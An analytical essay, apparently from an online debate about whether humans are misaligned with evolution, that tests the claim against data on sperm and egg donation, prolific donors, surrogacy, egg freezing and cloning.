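In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre and Cannell disagree about whether deciding not to have children differs from dying early. TekhneMakre admits that it is often hard to judge whether someone would have reproduced more by trying, but thinks that for many humans the answer is "yes, obviously". On this view, someone could have done better if they would have done so with a different goal in the same circumstances. This is true of a healthy man who chose to have no children, but not of an infertile man with no living relatives.

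Cannell's main case rests on humanity's enormous population, but he also argues that a brain running on 20 watts has to rely on proxies, which are simpler goals that usually correlate with fitness. If so, a person with ordinary desires may already be optimising for fitness as well as 20 watts allows. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* supports part of this argument by pointing out that attention, memory and planning use biological resources, which limits how much intelligence selection will produce.

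If only its goal has changed, the imagined maximiser can't calculate everything either, so it will use rules of thumb too. The difference is that it will drop a rule once it learns that the rule has stopped working. A commenter imagines a man of average intelligence whom a mutation has turned into a fitness maximiser. He hasn't thought of sperm donation and spends his evenings looking for unprotected sex. When somebody tells him that donating to a clinic would give him far more children, he immediately gives up sex to save his sperm. The commenter would call him a maximiser with weak cognitive skills but flawless motivation.

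Real people mostly don't react like this. They can see that contraception has separated sex from reproduction, and they go on wanting sex. Realising that a clinic would produce more children takes no more brainpower than planning a holiday. So the 20-watt argument explains why people evolved to use proxies, but not why they keep following one after learning that it no longer leads to the supposed goal.

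TekhneMakre adds that some of humanity's success is no evidence of what people want. Technology gives people power, which is useful for nearly any goal, and population growth may be a side effect. What people do once they have power to spare is more informative. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online material for If Anyone Builds It, observe that most tyrants in history did not even try to have thousands of children. Tyrants have less reason than anyone to worry about money, the law or disapproval. If those worries were all that held people back, powerful rulers would usually have behaved much more like maximisers.

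### Trying hard and choosing the best action

Tekofsky's essay claimed that some people already optimise for fitness. She described people who make every major decision with the number and quality of their future children in mind. They choose partners who are healthy and likely to be good parents, and give up careers that would leave no room for a family.

She withdrew the claim after discussing it with commenters. She had been using "optimiser" in its everyday sense. We might say that a student who studies every waking hour, except for one evening a week with her boyfriend, is optimising for grades. But the student wants something else as well as good grades, however much she wants them, so she isn't an optimiser in the strict sense. A strict optimiser would give up that evening to get slightly better grades.

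A fitness maximiser need not achieve the highest possible fitness. The commenter who invented the mutant also imagines a chess program whose only goal is to win, but which loses to a better program. The losing program made some bad moves, but it never gave up a chance of winning for something else. A fitness maximiser can be incompetent in the same way. It has to choose the available action it believes is best, but it may be wrong about which action that is.

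Fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm seem closer to real maximisers than Tekofsky's careful parents, but Gwern pointed out that even these doctors left easy opportunities unused. None of those he had read about seemed to have spent money on having more children, though they could have afforded a dozen surrogate pregnancies. Lack of skill can't explain this, because hiring surrogates only required money. Tekofsky replied that she had assumed surrogacy was mostly illegal, as she understood it to be in Europe, whereas some American states allow it. She had therefore thought a doctor would get into far more trouble by applying for many surrogates than by swapping samples at a sperm bank.

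Another commenter suggests checking whether people keep searching inventively for new ways to increase their fitness. Parents do search like this for dangers to their children, but very few people do so for ways to spread their genes.

Tekofsky also said that a change in herself had made the fitness explanation seem obviously right. During her first pregnancy, she began to feel part of an organism made up of many generations, whose needs came before her own. The commenter answered that a maximiser would have felt this way before pregnancy. It would already have cared about its cousins, with a weight of one eighth, and their children, with a weight of one sixteenth. A new baby needs more help than a cousin, so a maximiser might well shift its attention to the baby. But Tekofsky reported a change in what mattered to her, which fits an evolved attachment between mother and child much better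 than a calculation about genes.

### Zero, typical and best attainable

After specifying the maximiser, we still have to decide what score counts as bad. Here is the father of two again, measured against several benchmarks. The 60 is a made-up figure for what the same man would score with a new goal.

| Benchmark | Its score | The father's score in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No children | 0 | Above it |
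| A typical person in a stable population | 2 | 100% |
| The same man with a new goal | 60 | 3% |
| An entity made from his atoms | No obvious limit | Close to 0% |

In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell says success requires only a score that isn't near zero. He would count a future with a few million humans, in biological bodies or detailed simulations, as a partial success. By that standard, a fall in the human population from 8.3 billion to 5 million would not be a complete failure.

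He sets the standard so low because he is answering people who predict that AI will kill everyone, and zero is the right benchmark for a prediction of extinction. That benchmark is much less useful for finding out what people want.

A critic in the same thread guesses that the future will reach about 1% of the greatest possible value by evolution's standard, and calls that a failure even though the amount could still be very large. Cannell replies that maximum values are strange benchmarks because they may be almost unlimited. If the greatest attainable fortune is about $100 trillion, he argues, someone with $100 billion has only 0.1% of it, but nobody would say that this person had failed at being rich.

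That is true, but people count as rich because they have much more than others. Whether they have tried to maximise their wealth is a separate question. An heir who leaves $100 billion in a bank account and spends his days painting is extremely rich but isn't maximising his wealth. A street trader who takes every chance to earn and still dies with $5,000 may have been maximising hers all her life. The difference between them depends on how much each could have made by trying. The $100 trillion is irrelevant to this, because neither had any prospect of getting it.

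The comparison therefore weakens the critic's benchmark but doesn't support Cannell's. Reaching one per cent of an almost unlimited maximum is very weak evidence about anyone's motives, and so is scoring far above zero. It is much more informative to compare a person's score with the best they could have reached given their abilities and opportunities.

Another commenter thinks the two sides emphasise different true facts. Humans could pursue fitness much less than they do, for example if nobody cared about their children or relatives, or much more, for example if men paid their life savings to donate sperm.

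### What a claim of misalignment has to specify

Anyone who says that humans are badly misaligned with evolution should be able to answer these questions:

- Which fitness measure is the claim about?
- Is it about one person's score or a whole population's?
- What is different about the imagined maximiser, and from what age?
- What does it know at the start, and what could it find out?
- Which laws, resources and reactions from other people stay the same?
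- How far below the benchmark does a score have to be to count as bad?

For example, someone might claim that most healthy 20-year-old men in rich countries will have less than a tenth of the inclusive fitness they could have had. Each man would be compared with an imagined maximiser who has his abilities and savings, obeys the law and learns whatever is publicly available, while everyone else stays the same. The comparison would have to be made separately for each man, because the maximisers could not all succeed at once.

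## Sperm donation

A man who donates sperm can have dozens of children without paying for, raising or even meeting them. No other legal method gives an ordinary man so many genetic children for so little effort, so participants in the alignment debate often mention it. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online material for If Anyone Builds It, observe that people compete much harder for promotions and places at elite universities than for chances to donate. They add that sperm banks "pay the donors for their trouble, rather than the other way around". If many men wanted as many genetic children as possible, they would bid against each other for places, and the banks could charge them.

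Banks might pay donors even if some men would donate for free, because they need men who will turn up every week and whose sperm survives freezing. One participant in the debate looked up acceptance rates and reported that banks take only 1–10% of applicants and customers then pass over many of those. If that is right, a man who never applies gives up much less than he seems to.

### Getting accepted

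Pacey, Pennings and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men*, followed everyone who applied in 2018 and 2019 to donate to Cryos, a Danish sperm bank that also recruits in the United States. The bank could eventually release samples from 444 of the men (3.79%) to customers. The rate was 6.53% in Denmark and 1.03% in the United States, although the bank used the same procedures in both. The researchers all work for Cryos or sit on its advisory committee, but a clinic in Newcastle had earlier reported almost the same rate, 3.63%.

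The commenter's range is therefore about right for Cryos and Newcastle but too low for some other places. Pacey and colleagues list rates of 14.8% in Nigeria and 23% and 33% in China, though the 23% seems to exclude men the bank turned away at the very start.

An acceptance rate also doesn't separate men who lost interest from men whom the bank rejected. At Cryos, 55% of applicants withdrew or stopped replying. A fitness maximiser would do neither, so its chances of being accepted depend only on how often the bank rejects applicants.

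| Stage | Men who reached it | Gave up | Rejected | Pass rate among those who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application form | 11,712 | 4,230 | 1,372 | 81% |
| Semen analysis | 5,996 | 25 | 1,312 | 78% |
| Medical questionnaire | 4,659 | 2,042 | 1,782 | 32% |
| Medical consultation | 835 | 12 | 82 | 90% |
| Genetic and infection tests | 741 | 2 | 135 | 82% |
| Donating and final tests | 604 | 120 | 40 | 92% |

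(The bank also put 114 men on a waiting list at the start.) Multiplying the pass rates gives the chance that a man who never gives up will get through:

0.81 × 0.78 × 0.32 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.92 ≈ 0.14

This estimate is probably a little high, because some of the men who abandoned the medical questionnaire may have seen that their answers would disqualify them. Even so, persistence alone could raise an applicant's chances to more than three times the published rate.

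The sperm bank Cryos received about 2,900 applications a year in Denmark, which has roughly 40,000 men of each age in their twenties. Unless many of the applicants applied twice, roughly 7% of Danish men apply to this one bank at some point in their lives. But nearly half of the Danish applicants gave up, almost always before providing a sample.

Men would probably be much less willing to donate without pay. *Feasibility of an altruistic sperm donation program in Canada* assumed that a quarter of men aged 21 to 40 would know the country needed donors, 15% of those would be willing to donate, 3% of the willing would come forward, and 1.3% of those would pass the medical checks. These assumptions give about 60 donors out of 4.3 million men.

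Women who apply to donate eggs are no more likely to succeed. *An analysis of the outcome of 2,443 women applying to be donors* found that only 2.5% of applicants to Cryos's American egg bank ended up with eggs available for use.

### Children per donor

*The Morality of Sperm Donation* quotes the director of Cryos as saying that the average donor there will have 25 children and some will have more than 100. The average figure is over ten years old and comes from the company, but it is the most useful one for estimating how many children a new donor can expect.

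Banks seldom publish how many of their donors are never chosen. Cryos once turned away red-haired men because too few customers wanted them, so it must screen out some unpopular donors in advance. An average of 25 should already account for the unpopular donors who are accepted.

Donors in Britain have fewer children, because the law limits each donor to ten families. Diena.lt's *Šokiruojantys skaičiai*, a Lithuanian report on figures from the British regulator, counts 1,569 donors with at least 12 children each. Together they have at least 23,036 children, or about 15 each. At least 103 donors have 20 or more, and four have 41 or more. These 1,569 are the British donors with the most children, so a typical donor has fewer.

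Other countries are stricter. Belgium allows six women per donor, Austria three families, and Malta and Cyprus a single child. Enforcement is often poor. The Brussels Times' *'Systemic failure': Belgium reforms sperm donation scheme after donor scandal* (2026) reports that 37 women in Belgium became pregnant with sperm from one donor. In Austria, an MP complained in a party press release, APA-OTS's *Kugler* (2026), that hardly anyone checks the limit because nobody has the data. The Austrian government has promised a register for 2027.

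National limits also do little to restrict a donor whose bank exports to many countries. In 2025 the Nordic National Ethics Councils, which advise Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, called for limits that apply across borders. Live Action, an American campaign group opposed to sperm donation, reports that health ministers from eight EU countries joined the call for more regulation.

In July 2026, the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) proposed that the EU limit each sperm donor to 50 families at first, and later to 15 or fewer. Banks would also have to stop supplying a donor's sperm to new families 20 years after his first donation. Even 50 would be a large reduction, since some banks now allow 75 families and others set no limit. ESHRE's draft, *International limits on the number of offspring per gamete donor* (2025), drew 45 responses. Most respondents favoured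 an eventual limit of 15 or fewer, but the banks, which have money at stake, did not.

### What an application is worth

The expected number of children from applying is the chance of acceptance multiplied by the average number of children per donor. With the Cryos average of 25:

| Applicant | Chance of acceptance | Expected children |
|---|---|---|
| Any applicant to Cryos | 3.8% | 0.9 |
| An applicant in the United States | 1.0% | 0.3 |
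| An applicant in Denmark | 6.5% | 1.6 |
| An applicant who never gives up | 14% | 3.4 |

Applying to be a sperm donor therefore adds about as much to a man's expected genetic fitness as raising one more child, or three times as much if he is persistent. If new limits reduced the average to ten children per donor, a persistent applicant could still expect 1.4 children.

Donating sperm demands far less than raising a child. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* cites estimates that a middle-class child costs its parents hundreds of thousands of dollars. A rejected applicant loses a few hours, while an accepted one usually agrees to provide one or two samples a week for six months to a year and must avoid ejaculating for two or three days before each.

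As a rough guess, applying takes 10 hours and donating takes 200. The persistent applicant would then spend an average of 10 + 0.14 × 200 = 38 hours, or about 11 hours per expected child. A parent who spends two hours a day on a child for 18 years spends about 13,000 hours, more than a thousand times as long. Donating also doesn't stop a man from raising a family.

Cryos paid donors about €65–70 for each usable sample. At that rate, if a hundred samples lead to 25 children, a donor receives about €270 per child. Many men will give up a large part of their income to raise a child, yet banks have to pay men to have one whom somebody else will raise. These men mostly want something from having children other than copying their genes.

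Only a small number of men can have this opportunity. Older estimates put the number of American children born from donated sperm at 30,000 to 60,000 a year. Roughly two million American men turn 25 each year, so even the higher figure would come to 0.03 children each. The calculation applies to a lone maximiser among men who behave as they do now.

### Prolific donors

Another participant in the debate thinks we should focus on the most successful individuals, such as Genghis Khan and modern sperm donors, rather than on men who don't donate. The reason given is that evolution works through huge numbers of individuals, most of whom fail. The participant takes the successful ones as evidence that evolution has kept a group of humans who explicitly pursue fitness. Whether the donors support this claim depends on what they were trying to achieve.

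Jonathan Meijer, a Dutch musician, donated to clinics and sperm banks in several countries and found other recipients online. In 2017 the Dutch gynaecologists' association discovered that he had 102 children through 11 clinics in the Netherlands, where the guideline limit was 25 per donor, and told clinics to stop using him. He kept donating abroad and privately. In April 2023 a court in The Hague banned him from donating to new parents, with a penalty of €100,000 for each breach. According to ESHRE, at least 550 people were conceived with his sperm.

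Meijer's lawyer told the court that Meijer wanted to help people who could not otherwise have children. The court found that he had deliberately misled parents about how many children he already had. A fitness maximiser would have lied because the truth would have deterred parents, but so would a man who enjoyed having hundreds of women choose him. The court did not have to decide which motive he had. A good test would be whether he also tried to spread his genes in ways that brought him no gratitude, such as persuading his brothers to donate.

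Donald Cline, a fertility doctor in Indianapolis, used his own sperm to treat patients in the 1970s and 1980s but told them it came from young doctors or medical students. DNA tests have since identified more than 90 of his children. He told some of them that he had wanted to help women desperate for a baby and used his own sperm when he had no other. The tests exposed him only after he had retired. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for lying to investigators and received a suspended sentence.

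Cline's explanation may be self-serving, but an ordinary motive could explain his behaviour. A fertility doctor earns money and a good reputation when his patients become pregnant, and Cline's own sperm was free and always available. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* lists several similar cases, including Bertold Wiesner, who ran a clinic in London and may have fathered 300 to 600 children.

Another prolific donor seems to have made very little effort. Rudy (2025) reported for Fox News that the European Sperm Bank in Denmark began paying this man, then a student, for sperm in 2005. According to DW, the bank sent his samples to 67 clinics in 14 countries, and they led to at least 197 children. The bank has not disclosed the true number, which may be much higher.

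The donor appeared healthy and passed the routine screening. But Euronews (2025) reports that up to 20% of his sperm carried a mutation in TP53, a gene that normally prevents cells from becoming cancerous. Some of his donor-conceived children have developed cancer, and some have died. The sperm bank blocked him once it learned of the mutation and has admitted that it overused his sperm.

The sperm bank and its customers determined how many children the donor had. He may only have wanted some extra money as a student, but he has about a hundred times as many children as an average man. His case shows the risk of inferring a person's goals from their genetic fitness.

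Sperm donors are usually paid, but at least one has offered to pay for women to use his sperm. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, announced in 2024 that he had more than 100 biological children in 12 countries. He said he had started by helping a friend and continued because a clinic told him it was short of good donors. A Moscow clinic later offered free fertility treatment, at his expense, to women who used his stored sperm.

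A fitness maximiser would pay strangers to have its children. But a maximiser with Durov's fortune of more than $10 billion would have started long ago and spent more than 1% of it. That 1% alone could pay for 5,000 courses of treatment, if each costs $20,000.

Private donors' children are harder to count. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* mentions Ed Houben, who estimated in 2015 that he had about 136 children, and an Englishman who claimed 800. No sperm bank limits how many children such men have, and they can easily exaggerate the number. Finding recipients is also getting easier. Voxeurop's *Inside the ‘Tinder for sperm’* describes an app where new users say whether they want IVF, insemination at home or intercourse.

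Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some people who try hard to pass on their genes really want to beat the competition. That would fit a sperm donor who publishes the number of children he has fathered. They also accept that a few people may truly care about their genes. This is reasonable, since among billions of people, some will want odd things.

Ordinary donors have other motives. *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor* lists the main ones researchers have found: money, curiosity about their sperm quality, and altruism. In a 2020 survey cited by ESHRE, 18.8% of 233 active donors in Denmark and the United States preferred a limit of ten children or fewer. Another 48.5% were comfortable with more than 100 or thought the number didn't matter. A fitness maximiser would care about the number and would never want a limit on its own children, though it might want one for other donors.

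Even people who recommend donating do so for other reasons. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* presents it mainly as charity, on the grounds that donors with high IQs would have more intelligent children. It treats the donor's certainty of having offspring as an added benefit.

### Scoring a prolific donor

If Meijer's 550 children all grow up, he will have 275 times as many gene copies in the next generation as a father of two. That is extraordinary for one person, but it hardly changes the human gene pool. Each child carries half his genes, so together they carry the equivalent of 275 copies of his genome among 8.3 billion people, or about one part in 30 million. An allele that made up 20% of the pool before he started donating still makes up 20%. The effect is large only for very rare alleles, such as a mutation that nobody else had, which his donations could have taken from one copy to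 nearly 300.

If fitness means having a lineage that survives, he gained almost all of his fitness in his first few weeks as a donor. Ten children already make a surviving line close to certain, so the other 540 add almost nothing. Someone who wanted only to have living descendants could therefore obey the British ten-family limit and be almost as likely to succeed. The same limit would leave someone trying to maximise copies of their genes with hundreds fewer children.

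If DNA counts wherever it is, nine large vats of cultured cells would outscore all 550 children.

The TP53 donor's score needs an adjustment for children who die young. If a fifth of his sperm carried the mutation, about 40 of the 197 children inherited it. Even if none of those 40 had children, he would still have nearly 160 others. His fitness is therefore very high, but the mutation will probably become rarer in later generations because it kills many of its carriers.

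### Reasons for not donating

Defenders of the view that people pursue fitness argue that a sensible maximiser might avoid sperm banks, partly because a donor can't make sure that his children are brought up well. This would lower his fitness if donor children died young or had few children of their own. But their parents planned them and often paid a great deal to have them, and nearly all children in rich countries survive. Even if each donor child had only half as many children as one he raised himself, a donor with 25 children would do as well as a man who had raised 12 or 13.

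The worry about upbringing makes more sense if a man wants to pass on his beliefs and way of life. One participant defends avoiding sperm banks for this reason, arguing that people pursue a mixture of genetic and cultural inheritance. That may well describe many parents, but it also means they are willing to give up gene copies to pass on their culture.

Heavy donation provokes sanctions that affect fitness. Meijer faces ruinous penalties if he donates to new parents again, and some men report that women have refused to date them because they donated. A maximiser might therefore stop well before 550 children. But a man can legally donate to ten families in Britain, so fear of sanctions can explain why donors stop at that limit, though not why most men never apply.

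Sperm banks are too recent for men to have evolved a desire to donate. This explains the shortfall but doesn't reduce it. A man who passes up 25 children has the same fitness whether he lacked the desire to donate or considered donating and refused.

The novelty of sperm donation doesn't fully explain why more men don't donate, because people work hard for many things their ancestors never encountered, such as university degrees. Degrees bring status and money, which people wanted before degrees existed. Donating sperm brings a small fee and children the donor will probably never know, so it appeals mainly to men who need the money, like to help or enjoy having many biological children.

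## Egg freezing, surrogacy and cloning

A woman can't bear as many children as a prolific sperm donor can father, because she usually releases one egg a month, a pregnancy takes nine months, and her fertility ends in middle age. Egg freezing lets her use young eggs when she is older, and surrogacy lets other women carry her children. Cloning, if it ever worked in humans, would give a parent of either sex a child with all of their genes instead of half.

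### How many children come from frozen eggs

Egg freezing starts in the same way as in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a laboratory fertilises eggs outside the body. For about two weeks, a woman injects hormones that make many eggs mature at once. Most of these eggs would have died that month anyway, so she doesn't run out of eggs any sooner. A doctor then collects the eggs while she is sedated or under anaesthetic. Doctors collect about 7 to 14 eggs at a time from most women under 38, according to *Egg freezing*, a factsheet from Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA. The clinic freezes the eggs. Years later, it can thaw them, inject sperm into those that survive and transfer an embryo to the woman's womb.

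Few of these eggs become children. *Oocyte Cryopreservation for Medical and Planned Indications*, a guide for doctors, gives a birth rate per thawed egg of 7.4% for women who froze their eggs before 30 and 5.2% for those who froze them at 38 or later. It also includes predictions from a model by Goldman and colleagues of the chances of at least one, two and three births from ten mature eggs. Adding these chances gives the average number of children, leaving out rare fourth births.

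| Age at freezing | One or more births | Two or more | Three or more | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 or under | 69% | 30% | 9% | 1.1 |
| 38 | 45% | 11% | 2% | 0.6 |
| 40 | 30% | 5% | under 1% | 0.4 |
| 42 | 20% | 2% | under 1% | 0.2 |

The top row is probably too optimistic. At 7.4% per egg, ten eggs would produce 0.7 children, not 1.1. Druckenmiller Cascante, Grifo and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of age, mature oocyte number, and cycle number*, studied 731 women who had thawed their eggs at a New York clinic. Only 43% had a baby or an ongoing pregnancy, and the whole group had 370 babies or fetuses, about 0.5 per woman. Most had frozen their eggs in their late thirties, but even for a woman who freezes 12 eggs at 34, the team estimates a 52% chance of success, compared with 75% in a model based on IVF patients and egg donors.

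Most women who freeze their eggs haven't returned for them. UCLA Health reports that the number of elective egg-freezing cycles in the main American registry rose from 4,153 in 2014 to 16,436 in 2021. Of the women who froze eggs between 2014 and 2016, 5.7% had returned within five to seven years. The rate was highest, at about 8%, among women who froze their eggs at ages 38 to 42.

That follow-up is too short to show how many will ever return, since a woman who froze her eggs at 32 may still be waiting to use them at 38. In the Netherlands, *Outcomes of female fertility preservation with cryopreservation of oocytes or embryos* found that 12.3% had returned after five years and 25.5% after ten, though these figures include cancer patients and women who froze embryos. *Planned oocyte cryopreservation* found that 38.1% of patients had used their eggs after 10 to 15 years.

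If 38% of women return and each of them has half a child on average, freezing leads to about 0.2 births per woman. Some of these women would have conceived anyway, so the number of additional children must be lower.

Egg freezing mainly changes when births happen. A woman who wants one child and has it at 40 instead of 33 passes on the same number of gene copies. Freezing raises that number only if more of her eggs become children than would have without it. In the New York study, 57% of the women who had one child from frozen eggs still had eggs or embryos in storage. Some of them will return for a second child, but a fitness maximiser would try to use every egg. If she were too tired for another pregnancy, she would give the rest to another couple.

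### Does it matter when a child is born?

The date of a birth affects how much it adds to a parent's relative share of the gene pool. Suppose the population grows at a rate r. A child born later joins a larger population and makes up a smaller part of it. From then on the child's line keeps the same share on average, provided that its members reproduce at the same rate as everyone else. A birth at parental age a therefore has the weight

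e^(−ra)

If the population grows by 1% a year (r = 0.01), a birth at 40 counts for e^(−0.2) = 0.82 of a birth at 20. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, the later birth counts for 1.22 times as much as the earlier one, because there are fewer people by then.

The world's population is growing by a little under 1% a year, so postponing a child from 35 to 40 reduces the child's value by about 4%. Waiting has a small advantage in countries with shrinking populations, such as Japan, if the child's descendants will compete within those populations. But a woman there would have to wait 20 years to gain 22%, and fewer than half of the New York patients who thawed their eggs had a baby. The risk of having no child therefore matters far more than the effect of timing on a child's value. If fitness means lineage survival, only that risk matters, because a descendant counts the same whenever it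 was born.

### What a maximiser would do with her eggs

A fitness maximiser would freeze eggs in her early twenties. Works in Progress' *The truth about egg freezing* recommends freezing early because eggs age much faster than wombs, so a woman in her forties who uses eggs she froze in her twenties has roughly the same chance of success as she would have had then. Its two authors, who are in their late twenties, are freezing their eggs so that they can have the number of children they want, whereas a maximiser would always want more.

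Doctors collect a median of 18 eggs from patients under 30. About 80% of collected eggs are mature, according to *Planned Oocyte Cryopreservation Following the 2021 French Bioethics Law*. If 7.4% of mature eggs lead to a child, one collection yields roughly one child. PhillyVoice's *By sharing her egg-freezing journey, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez ignites public discourse* (2026) reports that a collection in the United States costs $10,000 to $15,000 and storage about $1,000 a year. A maximiser with an ordinary income could afford a few collections, but not surrogates for all the embryos.

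She could donate her eggs instead, and the recipients would pay for the treatment and carry the pregnancies. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine advises that no woman donate more than six times. Six donations in her twenties would produce about six children if the recipients used every egg, and fewer if they stopped once they had the family they wanted. But Cryos accepts only 2.5% of women who apply to donate eggs, so an application would produce at most 0.15 children on average, compared with 0.9 for a man who applies to the same company to donate sperm.

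HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026) reports that Britain had about twice as many new egg donors as new sperm donors in 2024, 1,570 against 800, although egg donation involves hormones and a surgical procedure. Women who came only to donate went through an average of 1.2 cycles that year, and their average age when they first registered was 27.9. A maximiser would have started nearly ten years earlier and returned until the clinic refused her. We would expect a single donation from someone who wants to help an infertile couple or who needs the money.

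### Surrogacy and very large families

A surrogate today usually carries an embryo made from other people's egg and sperm, so she passes on none of her own genes. A woman who uses surrogates can therefore have more genetic children than she could carry herself, but her supply of eggs still limits the number. A man who can pay for donor eggs and surrogates has almost no biological limit on how many children he can have.

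Mitsutoki Shigeta, the son of a Japanese billionaire, was 24 when Thai police found nine babies with their nannies in a Bangkok flat in 2014. The police linked him to at least 16 surrogate children and said he had paid the mothers between $9,300 and $12,500 each. The founder of a clinic he had used said Shigeta wanted 10 to 15 babies a year for the rest of his life. At that rate, he would have had 500 to 750 children after 50 years. He had also asked about freezing sperm for his old age, and talked of using his huge family's votes to win elections. Thailand banned commercial surrogacy in 2015, and in 2018 a Bangkok court gave him custody of 13 of the children.

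Xu Bo, the founder of a Chinese video game company, may have gone much further. Burleigh (2026), in *Chinese billionaire who has fathered more than 100 children*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that he was seeking parental rights to four unborn children in California and had at least eight others born or on the way. A judge refused him those rights in 2023, according to VnExpress' *Chinese gaming billionaire reportedly fathers 100-plus surrogate children*. His company had reportedly said that he had over 100 children by American surrogates. It now says that only 12 were born in the United States, and it denies a former girlfriend's claim that he has 300 around the world.

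Xu told the court he hoped that about 20 American-born children would one day take over his business. Social media accounts linked to him mentioned "50 high-quality sons" and the idea of his children marrying Elon Musk's. The Wall Street Journal also reported that another Chinese executive had ten daughters using eggs from American donors, some of them models, and meant to marry the girls to powerful men.

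People who are not billionaires have also used surrogates to have many children. In 2025 police in Arcadia, California, found that a couple had 21 children, most of them born to surrogates. Several of the surrogates said they had believed the couple had at most one child.

Most of these parents wanted heirs, votes or useful marriages, which require children who know who their father is and feel some loyalty to him. A maximiser would value children who had never heard of him just as much. Xu also wanted boys because he considered them superior. A maximiser could prefer sons because a rich man's son can have far more children than a daughter can, but Xu did not give that reason.

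The Wall Street Journal put the price of an American surrogacy at up to $200,000 per child. At that price:

| Money spent | Children |
|---|---|
| $500,000, the price of a family house | 2 |
| $10 million | 50 |
| $1.1 billion, Xu's reported fortune | 5,500 |

If Xu invested his capital at 4% a year after inflation, the income alone would pay for 220 children every year. He would run short of surrogates before he ran short of money. Researchers at Emory University counted about 40,000 embryo transfers to American surrogates between 2014 and 2020, or roughly 5,700 a year. If half of those led to a birth, having 5,500 children would require all the country's surrogates for nearly two years. In Britain, only 230 to 250 surrogates have IVF treatment each year.

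A maximiser would also have to raise the children or find people who would. If this added $300,000 per child, the fortune would still pay for 2,200 children. Even if Xu really has 100 children by American surrogates, having them has cost him $20 million, which is less than 2% of his money, or about 0.2% if he has only 12.

A rich maximiser would also use their will to pay their children for each grandchild. The Telegram founder Pavel Durov has told a French magazine that all his children, including those from his sperm donations, will have the same rights. Split equally between 106 children, his $12.1 billion would come to about $114 million each, but they could spend it on things other than having children.

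In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre concedes that very few people strongly pursue fitness, but would mostly count women who freely choose to have a dozen children as doing so. Such a woman has far fewer children than the hundred Xu is said to have, but without money for surrogates, she could not have had many more. Xu could afford to have many times more than a hundred, so she came much closer to her maximum than he did to his. Xu can't have been pursuing fitness very hard, though her dozen children alone don't show that she was pursuing it, because she may just love babies.

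### What a clone is worth

To clone an animal, a technician removes the nucleus from an egg, replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell and makes the egg start dividing. The embryo has the same nuclear DNA as the animal that supplied the body cell. A few genes outside the nucleus, in the mitochondria, come from the egg. A human clone would be an identical twin of the original, born decades later.

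One clone adds as many copies of a person's genes as two ordinary children, and the totals stay equal in the next generation if the clone and the ordinary children each have two children. The clone's two children each carry half of the original person's genes, and the ordinary children's four children each carry a quarter, so both groups add up to one full set.

A clone counts as one descendant for lineage survival. In the branching model with an average of two children per person, one child's line has a 20% chance of dying out, and two children's lines have a 4% chance of both dying out. Someone who wanted living descendants would therefore rather have two children than one clone.

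Making many clones is also a risky way to secure a lineage, because they would all share the same genetic weaknesses. People differ in the immune genes that help the body recognise infections, so an epidemic that kills one member of a family may spare another. A disease that could kill one clone could probably kill the rest. Farmers have had this problem with crops grown from cuttings, which are clones. In the mid-twentieth century, a soil fungus destroyed most of the world's Gros Michel banana plantations, and growers had to switch to another variety.

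In the same model, ten independent lines have about a 1 in 8 million chance of all dying out. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a disease kills everyone with a particular genome before they have children. Ten clones would have at least a 1% chance of leaving no descendants, about 80,000 times the earlier figure, and having a hundred clones wouldn't lower that minimum. Ten ordinary children, by several different partners, would be much safer. The danger mostly passes after one generation, since the clones' children would have different mothers or fathers and so different genomes. But those children would have to avoid one another as partners, because they would be genetically half-siblings, although legally they would be cousins or something similar.

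### Can anyone clone a person?

Nobody has shown that they have cloned a human being. Scientists in China have cloned monkeys, which are the closest relatives of humans that anyone has cloned this way:

| Clones | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaques from fetal cells (2018) | 79 | 21 | 2 |
| Macaques from adult cells (2018) | 181 | 42 | 2, which soon died |
| Macaques from a young gene-edited male (2019) | 325 | 65 | 5 |
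| A rhesus monkey called Retro (2024) | 11 | 7 | 1 |

The scientists who produced Retro gave the cloned embryo the placenta-forming cells of an ordinary IVF embryo, because clones often fail when the placenta develops badly. Retro was over two years old and healthy when they announced the result, but one success isn't enough to show how well the method works.

At these success rates, a fitness maximiser should not use cloning even where the law permits it. The 2019 experiment needed 13 surrogates for every clone. In Britain, 38% of embryo transfers for patients under 35 lead to a birth. At that rate, 13 surrogates who each received one ordinary embryo would have about five children. Five children carry as many copies of the parent's genes as two and a half clones. They would also be less likely than clones to die in the womb or soon after birth, as many cloned animals do.

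Most countries with advanced fertility medicine forbid human reproductive cloning. Britain made it a crime in 2001, a Council of Europe protocol prohibits it in ratifying countries, and China made it a crime to implant a cloned human embryo in 2021. The United States has no federal law against it, but several states ban it, and the Food and Drug Administration says nobody may try without its permission. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005.

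A living person can't be cloned, so not having a clone doesn't add to anyone's shortfall in fitness. Cloning is still useful as a hypothetical offer.

### Eggs and sperm from body cells

Researchers are also trying to turn ordinary body cells into eggs and sperm, and have done so in mice. In 2023 Katsuhiko Hayashi's team in Japan made eggs from the skin cells of male mice and fertilised them with sperm from other males. About 1% of the embryos (7 of 630) became live pups.

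Human cells have proved harder. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and made the eggs discard half of the chromosomes, as an egg normally does. The team fertilised 82 eggs made this way. About 9% grew for six days, to the stage at which a clinic might transfer an embryo, but all had the wrong set of chromosomes. The team expects it will be at least ten years before anyone can try this in patients.

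The Oregon method still uses up one donated egg per attempt. Growing eggs from stem cells, as Hayashi did, would avoid this, and a woman could have thousands of eggs even at 60. Only money and the supply of surrogates would limit how many children she could have, as they do now for a rich man. The most children a man can have is now far higher than the most a woman can have, and that difference would nearly disappear.

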